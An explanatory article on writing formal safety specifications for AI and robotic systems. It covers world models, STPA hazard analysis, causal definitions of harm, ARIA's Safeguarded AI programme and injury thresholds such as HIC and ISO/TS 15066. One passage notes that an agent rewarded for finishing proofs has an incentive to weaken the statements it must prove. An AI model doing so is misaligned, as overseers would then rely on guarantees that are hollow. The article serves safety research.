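# Grounding safety specifications in the variables of a formal world model

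## What a formal specification can and cannot mention

A formal safety specification states in mathematical notation which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers and medical devices, then try to prove that a design meets them. Some AI researchers want to do the same for AI systems whose actions affect the physical world. Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the world, and the specification can refer only to variables in that model. If the model has no variable for temperature, for example, the specification cannot refer to burns. The value of a safety proof therefore depends on how well the model's variables represent the harms people care about.

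### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions may change the state of the world. A safety specification formally states, in the world model's variables, which behaviours are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The world model lets engineers verify relations between the system's inputs and outcomes in the world, such as where a motor moves an arm. Without it, they could verify only relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that a motor command never exceeds some voltage.

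An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. Let A be a set of actions, S a set of world states and O a set of observations. A policy, the rule by which the AI system acts, is a function

π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)

The star stands for a finite sequence of any length, and Δ(A) for the set of probability distributions over A. The policy thus takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. A world model is a function

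m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where P stands for the set of all subsets. Given the present state and an action, m returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A single distribution would do for a fair die. A set of them is for cases where the modeller does not know which distribution is right, a condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for human behaviour in particular: the model lists a range of things a person might do, with no claim to predict which, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

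A specification ψ is a function from policies and world models to numbers between 0 and 1,

ψ : Π × M → [0,1]

where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The number could be, for example, the lowest probability that the model allows for an accident-free shift. The verifier takes the same policy and model and computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range that someone has declared permissible.

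ψ takes a policy and a model as arguments, but not the world itself. If two situations differ in the world but correspond to the same element of S, no choice of ψ can treat them differently. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, and to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". Both requirements depend on what the specification includes, so neither requires the model to represent a harm that the specification omits. The only requirement that addresses harm itself is an informal one, that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk.

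The paper's own sketch of a household robot shows how easily a gap opens. The specification asks that no harm come to humans. The entry for the world model lists the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the constraints on the robot, and it includes no human body. (The sketch of a medical diagnosis system, a few lines further on, does include one.)

### A robot arm with two variables

Take a robot arm that works at a bench beside a person. Its model tracks two state variables, that is, quantities whose values may change over time: d, the distance to the person in metres, and v, the speed of the tool in metres per second. A state is one pair of values, such as d = 1.2 and v = 0.8. A trajectory is a sequence of states that the model allows. A predicate is a condition that is either true or false in each state, such as "d is below 0.5". The arm's safety rule combines two predicates: always,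 if d is below 0.5 then v is at most 0.25. In symbols:

□(d < 0.5 → v ≤ 0.25)

The box is the "always" operator of temporal logic, which deals with truth over time. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains it for TLA+, a language in which engineers specify software designs. "Always P" is true in a state if P holds there and in every later state. A system has the property if "always P" is true at the start of every trajectory, so that P holds in every state the system can reach. Engineers then call P an invariant. The trajectory (1.2, 0.8), (0.7, 0.5), (0.4, 0.2) satisfies the arm's rule. If the last speed were 0.3, the trajectory would break the rule, because a single such state anywhere in a shift is enough to break it. The arm may move at any speed while d is 0.5 or more.

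The rule is short, but verifying it requires calculating when the arm must begin to brake. Suppose the tool approaches the person at 1 metre per second and the arm can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. Slowing to 0.25 metres per second takes 0.3 seconds, in which the tool travels about 0.19 metres, so if the person stands still, the arm must begin to brake by d = 0.69 metres. If the model lets the person walk towards the arm at up to 1.6 metres per second, the person can cover another 0.48 metres in that time, and the arm must begin to brake at about 1.17 metres. A controller that begins to brake at 0.8 metres provably keeps the rule in the model where the person stands still, but can break it in the model where the person can walk.

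Temporal logics have limits of their own. In TLA+, as Wayne points out, an author cannot directly state a deadline such as "the arm stops within ten steps of someone pressing the button". The usual workaround is to add a variable that records past states, which turns the deadline into a condition on a single state. An author also cannot state that something is possible, for instance that the person could still switch the arm off, because a TLA+ property must hold of each trajectory on its own. Other logics can express more, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow probabilistic and counterfactual statements in specifications. But a stronger logic only gives the author more ways to combine predicates, without supplying the predicates themselves. Under any formal method, to use Wayne's example, someone who cannot formalise the notion of a bird cannot prove that an app recognises birds.

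If the arm has a glue nozzle at 200 °C on its end, the nozzle could move towards the person's wrist at 0.1 metres per second, touch it and burn it, and every state on that trajectory would satisfy the rule. The arm could also close its gripper on a finger and hold still, breaking the finger while v is 0, which is within the speed limit.

No other rule over d and v alone would solve the problem. Suppose d and v take the same values at every moment of two afternoons, but the nozzle is cold on one and hot on the other. Every predicate on d and v then has the same truth value at corresponding moments of both afternoons. The truth of a formula built from these predicates with words like "not", "if" and "always" depends only on those values, so every such formula has the same result for both afternoons. The rule must therefore either permit the burn or also forbid the harmless afternoon.

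Forbidding both is sometimes the right choice. The rule "always, d is at least 0.5" keeps the nozzle off the wrist without mentioning heat. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions conservative, meaning that they aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. Under this rule, the arm can never hand anybody a part. The verifier also cannot check the claim "if d stays above 0.5, nobody gets burned", because the model includes neither glue nor heat. An engineer has to argue for that claim outside the model, and the argument fails if the nozzle spits glue or the arm drops a hot workpiece that rolls.

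### Missing, too coarse, or misread

The burn and the crushed finger are cases of a missing variable, since the model has no variable for temperature or gripping force. A variable can also be present but too coarse. The distance d bears on injury, but as a single number it merges states that differ greatly in danger. A tool 0.3 metres from a forearm and a tool 0.3 metres from an eye are the same state in the model, so the author must set one speed limit for both, either strict enough for the eye or lenient enough for useful work near the forearm. A missing variable is the extreme case of coarseness, since a model without temperature merges all temperatures, but the two problems need different repairs. A missing variable requires a new quantity, with its own sensor and its own account of how it changes, whereas a coarse one requires the author to split a quantity already in the model.

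The remaining failure is a variable that means something other than the rule's author thinks. Suppose the author takes d to be the gap between the nearest points of arm and person, while the model's programmer measured it from the tip of the tool to the centre of the person's chest. At d = 0.6 the person's outstretched hand may already be on the tool, yet the rule still lets the tool move at full speed. The formula and its proof are identical under both readings, so the formal text doesn't reveal the mistake. A missing variable is easier to find, because a careful reader can compare a list of harms with the list of symbols.

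Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a real example from a benchmark of AI systems that translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The testers supplied a deliberately false step, from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became a provable theorem. The proof was valid, but x no longer stood for the quantity in the informal step.

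### Two scales, and what they leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model and kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in training data and implementation | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition and preference |
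| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against human-made models | Natural language, with a black-box AI system to interpret it |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that tie some human concepts to physical states |
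| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

The arm's rule belongs at Level 3 of the right-hand column. The paper puts models that engineers build by hand at Level 4 or 5, but that seems too high for this one because nobody has derived it from physics.

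A higher level would not supply the missing variables. A sound abstraction is a coarser model that allows at least every behaviour of the detailed one, once those behaviours are translated into the coarser model's variables. A model with only d and v could meet that standard by allowing every motion that physics allows, and still have no variable for temperature. Lower on the scale, the variables of a black-box simulator are whatever training produced, and someone first has to find out which of them correspond to concepts people use, a task known as the ontology identification problem. A Level 4 specification puts the meaning of a word like "injury" in the weights of a network, where an auditor will struggle to inspect it. A Level 7 specification has no gap by definition, but the level describes a goal without giving a method for reaching it.

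Better accuracy does not close the gap either. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound that accounts for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property that the verifier proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For an arm that takes ten steps a second over an eight-hour shift, n is 288,000, and an ε of one in a million lowers the bound to about 0.75. But this bound covers only wrong predictions about d and v, and the burn can happen even if the model predicts both correctly for the whole shift.

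### Cheaper proofs

For decades, the proof took the most work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of CompCert, a C compiler, at about 3 person-years, and that of the operating system kernel seL4 at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. People who spend years on a proof tend to think hard about what they are proving. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that readers could rely on those researchers' reputations, on peer review, and on the systems that others later built on the verified ones.

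Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A library that decodes an X-ray wrongly can still satisfy this property, because the property doesn't cover whether the decoded image is correct unless an assertion checks it.

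Keles credits the announcement with stating its limits and wants that to become the norm. On this view, people should say which properties of a system have been verified rather than call the system "formally verified". For the arm, an accurate label would be "verified that the modelled tool speed stays at or below 0.25 metres per second whenever the modelled distance is below 0.5 metres". The label is clumsy, but a safety officer who reads it might well notice that it doesn't mention heat and ask about it.

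When an AI system writes the model and the specification as well as the proof, the weak point becomes whether the model and specification match what they are meant to describe. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which frontier models wrote TLA+ descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the actual code. One description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed systems, kept old votes that the real program overwrites. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a verification company, so they have an interest in concluding that specifications need care, but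 the figures come from other people's work. If anything, the figures understate the problem for physical systems, because software has source code to compare the model with and the person at the bench has none.

The same concern now shapes a public research programme, Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first thesis, published in early 2024, planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In November 2025 David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so much of the specialised machine learning the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped that strand. Dalrymple's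 successor, Ammann, wrote version 2.0 of the thesis, dated May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for the cancelled strand has gone to tools for modelling and verification, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that cybersecurity is the first field of application. The programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit them, including tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. A counterexample generated from the arm's model will be a sequence of values of d and v, so it cannot include the hot nozzle. That has to come from another source, such as an engineer who remembers an accident or an AI system that criticises proposed specifications,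 a use that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

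## Turning a harm into a condition on state variables

Someone writing a specification to rule out burns has to start with the burn and work out which variables it involves, because a proof about d and v won't reveal that the model leaves out heat. Safety engineers have a routine for this. Some philosophers and computer scientists have instead proposed defining harm in terms of cause and effect, which requires more of the model.

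### From a loss to a constraint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that grew out of the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats safety as a matter of control, because a system can cause an accident even when each component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced a signal, so the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

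The analysis begins with losses, which are anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of private data. For the robot arm, two losses are injury to the person at the bench (L-1) and damage to a workpiece (L-2). A loss should not name a component or a cause, so "injury from a faulty brake" would be a mistake.

The analyst then looks for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case surrounding conditions. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers control only part of what produces a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest town, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, even if the wind carries the material away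 from people.

A hazard must also be a state that the system can do without. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but nobody would build an aircraft to prevent it. For the same reason, "the person is within 0.5 metres" is not a hazard for an arm that hands over parts. "The tool moves faster than 0.25 metres per second while the person is within 0.5 metres" is one. As a predicate, with ∧ for "and", it reads

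d < 0.5 ∧ v > 0.25

To get a constraint, the analyst inverts the hazard. "Never both" is logically the same as "if d is below 0.5, then v is at most 0.25", which is the arm's original rule. The rule now has a recorded reason, because Leveson and Thomas attach to each constraint the hazard it prevents, and to each hazard the losses it can lead to. The same procedure produces rules for the accidents that the original model could not represent:

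| Hazard | Losses | Constraint | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: the tool moves fast near the person | L-1 | □(d < 0.5 → v ≤ 0.25) | None |
| H-2: the glue nozzle is hot and uncovered near the person | L-1 | □((T > T_max ∧ d < 0.5) → c) | T, nozzle temperature; c, "the cover is closed" |
| H-3: the gripper squeezes part of the body | L-1 | □(b → F ≤ F_max) | b, "a body part is between the jaws"; F, gripping force |
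| H-4: the arm lets go of a part above the person | L-1, L-2 | □(u → k) | u, "the part is above the person"; k, "the gripper holds the part" |

T_max and F_max stand for limits that have to come from data on injuries.

A verifier would have to reject every controller under the more obvious constraint for H-2, that a hot nozzle never comes within 10 centimetres of skin, because the arm has no command that would enforce it. The person can reach out and touch a stationary nozzle, and a nozzle at 200 °C does not cool in the time that takes. The arm can, however, close a cover. If the cover takes 0.25 seconds to close and the person walks towards a stationary arm at up to 1.6 metres per second, the cover must start to close when d is 0.9 metres. The rule "always, d is at least 0.5" is also unenforceable if the arm cannot retreat fast enough when somebody walks up to the bench.

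Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage and adding more detailed ones later if necessary. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since "the arm is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify which states are unsafe.

### Commands in context

In the later steps of STPA, the analyst looks for ways a controller could violate the constraints. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, with commands going out and feedback coming in. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. For example, withholding the command "open the gripper" leads to H-3 if a finger is between the jaws, and giving it leads to H-4 if a part hangs above the person's feet.

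Both conditions can hold at once. An 8-kilogram part weighs about 78 newtons, and with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each of two jaws has to press with about 78 newtons to hold it. Suppose, for illustration, that F_max is 60 newtons and that a finger is trapped against the part while the part hangs over the person's feet. The constraint for H-3 requires the gripper to loosen and the constraint for H-4 requires it to hold, so no controller can satisfy both. The engineer has to change the design, for example by letting the arm carry parts only above the bench, so that a dropped part lands there.

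Part of this search is mechanical. *FSTPA-I*, a formal version of the hazard identification step, requires the engineer to specify the state variables with their possible values, the timing properties of the commands, and the safety constraints. It concentrates on variables with finitely many values. If b, u and k are yes-or-no variables, there are eight combinations, and for each the engineer can ask whether giving the command is hazardous and whether withholding it is. A program can list all 16 questions, but none of them will mention a finger if nobody has declared b.

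### Harm as a causal verdict

Whether the arm violated a hazard constraint does not determine whether it harmed anyone. If the person slips and hits their head on the parked arm, L-1 has occurred even though the arm satisfied every constraint. The arm could also violate the speed limit by shoving the person out of the way of a falling object, which may save their life. Causal definitions of harm are meant to distinguish such cases.

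Dalrymple and colleagues summarise one in an appendix, as a starting point for specifications. It comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). The definition needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each one from the values of its direct causes. Some variables have no equation because their values come from outside the model. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. Everything downstream then changes according to the equations, and everything upstream stays as it was. Roughly, X = x rather than X = x′ causes Y = y rather than Y = y′ if Y would have been y′ had X been x′. (The full definition of causation is more complicated.)

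The definition of harm adds two things to this model. One variable, the outcome, has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of its values, with 1 the best. There is also a default utility, the level that counts as normal in the situation. An event X = x causes harm if

(i) the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default, and

(ii) for some alternative x′, X = x rather than x′ causes the actual outcome rather than one with a higher utility.

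Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), use a default action where Beckers and colleagues use a default utility. For a finite set of outcomes, their measure is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome, U the utility and ā the default action. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. This definition gives an amount of harm, whereas the other gives a yes or no. The max prevents a benefit to one person from cancelling a harm to another. Richens and colleagues propose that an agent subtract this harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the utility it tries to maximise.

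Suppose a heavy workpiece slides off a shelf towards the person's head, and the arm has three options. The utilities are invented. The two "default utility" columns apply Beckers and colleagues' definition, and the two "default action" columns apply Richens and colleagues' measure.

| The arm's action | Result | Utility | Default utility 1 | Default utility 0.5 | Default action: stay still | Default action: catch |
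|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Head injury | 0.2 | Harm | Harm | 0 | 0.8 |
| Push the person aside | Bruised shoulder | 0.8 | Harm | No harm | 0 | 0.2 |
| Catch the workpiece | No injury | 1 | No harm | No harm | 0 | 0 |

If the default utility is 1, meaning that an uninjured worker is the norm, the push counts as harm because catching the workpiece would have been better. If the default action is to stay still, the same push causes no harm. Under either definition, a different default reverses the result. When staying still is the default action, it can never count as harm, however easily the arm could have helped, but Beckers and colleagues' definition counts it as harm at both default utilities.

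The verdict also depends on which actions the model includes. Suppose the default utility is 1 but the model has no "catch" action. The bruised shoulder is still below the default, but the only alternative to the push is staying still, which is worse. The push therefore doesn't count as a harm. If an engineer adds "catch" to the model, the same push counts as a harm.

A hazard predicate therefore requires state variables, limits on their values, and a description of how they change. A causal definition of harm requires more:

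- an outcome variable with a utility for each value
- a default utility or a default action
- a set of alternative actions
- equations that remain correct under interventions, a property that a coarser version of the model may lose

Dalrymple and colleagues call doing this in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge". For a robot arm at a bench, leaving aside I-beams, forklifts and other robots, the hazard route looks more practical. The causal route is most useful where the arm has to choose between injuries.

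### Harm relative to doing nothing

In ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann gives an example of a causal specification, which caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The comparison matters because people also get hurt without the system. If workers who lift parts by hand injure themselves in 4 of every 1,000 shifts, a robot arm would fail an absolute limit of 1 injury per 1,000 shifts even when switched off.

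The specification has at least two readings. Suppose injuries fall from 4 to 3 per 1,000 shifts when the arm is running. If the specification compares the two rates, the arm passes. But the specification could also limit the injuries that would not have happened without the arm, and the two rates do not determine how many there are. The arm might prevent one of the four back injuries and cause no new ones, or it might prevent all four and crush three fingers on shifts that would otherwise have had no injuries. An experiment that ran the arm on randomly chosen shifts would produce the same two rates in both cases.

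The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues define returns probabilities for each action separately, so on its own it can only be used to compare injury rates. To bound the injuries that the arm causes, the model must also specify, through the causal equations, what would have happened on the same shift under the other action.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If it means holding still, an arm whose gripper has closed on a finger will keep crushing it. If it means cutting the power, a held part may fall. If it means that nobody installed the arm, the baseline includes the back injuries from lifting by hand. No proof can establish which definition is right. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks and safety specifications, and the programme includes research on how to organise that.

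### Proxies and optimisation

Injury is hard to express as a single number, so authors often use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to define and measure, such as contact force. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy can closely match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises against it. This is Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart and is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

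Suppose the arm measures contact force at its wrist and the specification limits that reading. Suppose also that one in 10,000 possible motions pins the person against the bench with the arm's elbow, where the wrist sensor registers nothing. An engineer who tests 100 random motions has about a 1% chance of seeing a motion that pins the person. A planner that searches a million motions for the fastest permitted one will examine about 100 such motions, and it may well choose one if they are fast because they cut through the space where the person stands.

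Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with unbounded scores, so that a system can fully satisfy the specification and gains nothing by optimising it further. This would keep the arm from endlessly trying to lower the wrist reading, but it would not stop the planner in this example, which optimises speed and needs only a motion that satisfies the specification.

Task success is another poor proxy for safety. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of robot control policy on six simulated manipulation tasks with deliberately introduced faults, such as releasing an object before the receiver was ready or swapping the roles of two objects in the instruction. It checked the record of each run against safety rules, separately from whether the robot completed the task. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed the task despite a safety violation. A predicate on the final state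 alone would miss a violation that happened earlier in the run, which is one reason to write safety rules about whole trajectories. The state in the paper's formal model consists of the robot, the objects and environmental parameters, with no separate component for a person, so a violation does not yet measure injury.

### Rules stricter than necessary

An author who distrusts a proxy can choose a conservative predicate, which is stricter than safety requires. Dalrymple and colleagues' most sweeping examples require an AI system to have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, or to learn anything about it. The objection is that such conditions forbid most of what makes a system useful. For example, a robot arm with no incentive to influence anything would have no reason to glue two parts together.

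A strict rule can also create danger, because a conservative predicate is sufficient only for the hazards its author had in mind. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocks them until measurements such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels hydroplaned and the measurements did not meet the condition. With the reversers blocked, the aircraft overran the runway and hit a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, the weight switches did not activate after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. The rule was strict enough to prevent reverse thrust in the air, but it contributed to a different hazard,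 an aircraft that cannot stop.

### Fifty-three requirements for a lock complex

The Princess Marijke lock complex in the Netherlands is a real example of these choices. It has two locks and a movable flood barrier between the Rhine and a canal to the port of Amsterdam. At high water the barrier closes and ships use the locks. In *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke lock complex*, Groote and Volk (2025) described the control software in 374 lines of mCRL2, a formal modelling language, and verified 53 requirements. Some requirements state that a bad event never happens, and others that a wanted one eventually does. One took more than 200 lines of logic, mainly because lights, motors and sensors can fail in the model.

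One of their rules avoids the kind of problem the pilots had. Gates may move only when the traffic lights show red. If the same rule applied to the flood barrier, one broken bulb could keep the barrier open during a flood. In the model, the barrier may therefore close once the controller has set its lights to red, whatever the lights actually show. The condition uses the variable for the command instead of the one for the sensor reading.

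An earlier team had described the same complex in just under 3,000 lines and automatically generated a controller from a list of requirements. The list lacked at least one essential safety requirement, and the controller could start engines during an emergency. The team's simulations did not reveal the problem, and they learned of it only when Groote and Volk pointed it out. A controller generated from a list of requirements will meet them, so checking it against the same list cannot reveal a missing requirement. Groote and Volk wrote the model and the requirements separately, and conflicts between the two led them to correct the model several times.

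Other questions had no settled answer. A national standard requires the lights to turn red when a lock enters an emergency, but it was unclear whether an operator may switch them back to green before the emergency ends. Groote and Volk asked experts, who replied only that the question was interesting and relevant. The model allows the switch, as the earlier one did, although Groote and Volk find this unnatural. They worked mainly from public information and deliberately did not discuss the model in detail with the operator, so their proofs concern a reasonable controller, which may differ from the one the operator wants.

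The model's data types cover commands, gates, the paddles that let water in and out, the barrier, the lights, and whether the water is level on both sides of a gate, but not ships. The rule that gates move only while the lights are red is therefore a proxy for "no gate closes on a ship", and the controller can follow it and still close a gate on a ship whose skipper ignored the light.

### Writing specifications in 2026

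Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe specification as a persistent bottleneck. Requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. A phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only once somebody has specified the context, the uncertainty and the operating mode. For the arm, if the sensor can misread d by 0.1 metres, the controller must apply the speed limit whenever the sensor reads below 0.6 metres. Otherwise, the tool could still be moving fast when the true distance is below 0.5 metres.

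AI models can draft formulas from such texts. Zheng and colleagues warn that a draft can be syntactically valid and still misstate the requirement, omit an exception or add an assumption that the physical system does not support. They want AI models to propose specifications, and they want consistency checks, test results and human review to determine whether the proposals are right. A consistency check could detect the conflict between holding a part and releasing a finger, but not a missing exception for cleaning the nozzle, because the formula is consistent without it.

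AI models can also help find hazards that nobody thought to list. Zheng and colleagues describe SAFE, a system that reads accident reports, including sketches of the road, and turns them into structured descriptions of crashes that a simulator can replay. A similar tool for factory accidents might have helped identify the hot nozzle as a hazard, but only if someone had already reported such a burn.

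*Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification Synthesis* (Figat, Mackey and Ingham, 2026) starts from a general objective rather than from losses. In its example, a team of robots has to stack boxes into a tower. The designer refines the objective from the mission to single robots and then to their subsystems, using the same set of concepts at each level. This produces a model for simulation and, eventually, program code. The subsystem constraints include a top speed of 1 metre per second, a maximum gripping force and a minimum energy reserve. They look like safety constraints but are listed without the loss each one should prevent. A limit on gripping force could protect the motor, the box or somebody's hand, and each would need a different limit.

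## Physical injury as a set of measurable thresholds

Limits such as F_max, the greatest force with which the gripper may squeeze a body part, come from biomechanics, the study of how forces act on the body. For more than sixty years, researchers in this field have worked to express injury in quantities a sensor can record, first for cars and later for robots.

### From broken skulls to a legal limit

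Researchers cannot fracture a living person's skull to measure how much force it withstands, so they combine tests on volunteers, cadavers and crash dummies. Volunteers can report pain, but only under loads that do no lasting damage. Researchers can use cadavers to find the loads that break bones, but not those that cause pain or loss of consciousness. Crash dummies don't fracture or feel pain, but their sensors give nearly the same reading each time an engineer repeats a test.

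To connect a dummy's reading to an injury, researchers first grade injuries by severity. The usual scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment) according to the threat to life. They then fit a risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury of at least a given grade at each value of a measured quantity. A regulator then chooses a tolerable risk and sets the dummy's limit at the corresponding value.

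For the head, the measured quantity is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = max over t₁ < t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity (g), the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and times are in seconds. The bracket is the average acceleration over the interval, and the HIC uses the interval that gives the highest result. The exponent comes from experiments at Wayne State University in which researchers dropped cadaver heads onto hard surfaces. A skull can withstand higher accelerations for shorter times, and an exponent of 2.5 roughly fits that trade-off. Doubling the duration of a constant acceleration doubles the HIC, and doubling the acceleration multiplies it by about 5.7.

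For people inside cars, *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, defines crashworthiness by the forces and accelerations on crash-test dummies. For an adult dummy, the head injury criterion (HIC), calculated over an interval of at most 15 milliseconds, may not exceed 700. A constant 74 g for 15 milliseconds reaches that limit, and so does 114 g for 5 milliseconds. The limit is 570 for a dummy of a three-year-old and 390 for one of a one-year-old.

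A HIC of 700 is far from a guarantee that nobody gets hurt. According to a widely used curve that Hertz fitted in 1993 to skull fractures in cadavers, the probability of a fracture of AIS grade 2 or worse is

P = Φ((ln HIC − 6.96) / 0.85)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 31% at 700 and 47% at 1,000, an older US limit that used a longer interval. A car can therefore pass the test with a three in ten chance of a fractured skull, in a crash that few drivers ever have.

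In a formal specification, "HIC ≤ 700" is a condition on a stretch of trajectory, so a verifier cannot check it on a single state. The world model also has to include head acceleration. Criteria for other parts of the body need other variables. For the chest, NHTSA's *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* lists the viscous criterion, which multiplies the velocity of the chest by its compression as a fraction of its depth.

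The dummy limits seem to have worked. NHTSA (1995) credited Standard No. 208, together with a seat belt campaign, with saving thousands of lives a year. It also noted that the dummy in the frontal test rarely hit the windshield header or the A-pillars beside the windshield, so the HIC limit did little for people whose heads hit those parts. NHTSA later required padding there and tested 154 matched pairs of impacts in vehicles from before and after the rule. It reported that the average HIC fell from 909.9 to 667.5, but it did not yet have enough crash data to show whether the padding reduced injuries. On Hertz's curve, the two averages correspond to fracture risks of about 43% and 29%.

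Standard No. 208 protects only vehicle occupants, not pedestrians. NHTSA's proposal *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection*, which has a 2024 docket number, would add a head protection standard for pedestrians. The HIC formula has no term for rotation, so a blow that twists the head without accelerating its centre much can injure the brain at a low HIC.

### Limits for 29 places on the body

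Robot makers needed lower limits than car makers did, because a worker may touch a robot every day. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One of its four modes, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits force and pressure at 29 body locations. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, unintended contact under ISO/TS 15066 must not load the body beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable.

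A rule about injury can set its limit at the onset of pain. Pain normally begins before tissue is damaged, so this limit should also rule out injury. Researchers can calibrate it with volunteers, whereas accurate data on mild injuries in living people barely exist, because most injury data come from cadavers, dummies and reconstructed accidents (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The limit is a conservative predicate of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

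ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away. In transient contact, it hits a body part that can recoil, and the load lasts less than half a second. The transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones, except for the skull, forehead and face.

The limits are now in ISO 10218-2:2025, the main safety standard for installing industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition and with ISO/TS 15066. Clause 5.14.6 includes power and force limiting in the binding text and refers to the table of limits in Annex M, but that annex is still informative. An installer must therefore address contact forces and in practice will use these limits, but is not strictly required to adopt each one. Annex L, which is binding, gives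 the formula for the distance a moving robot must keep from people.

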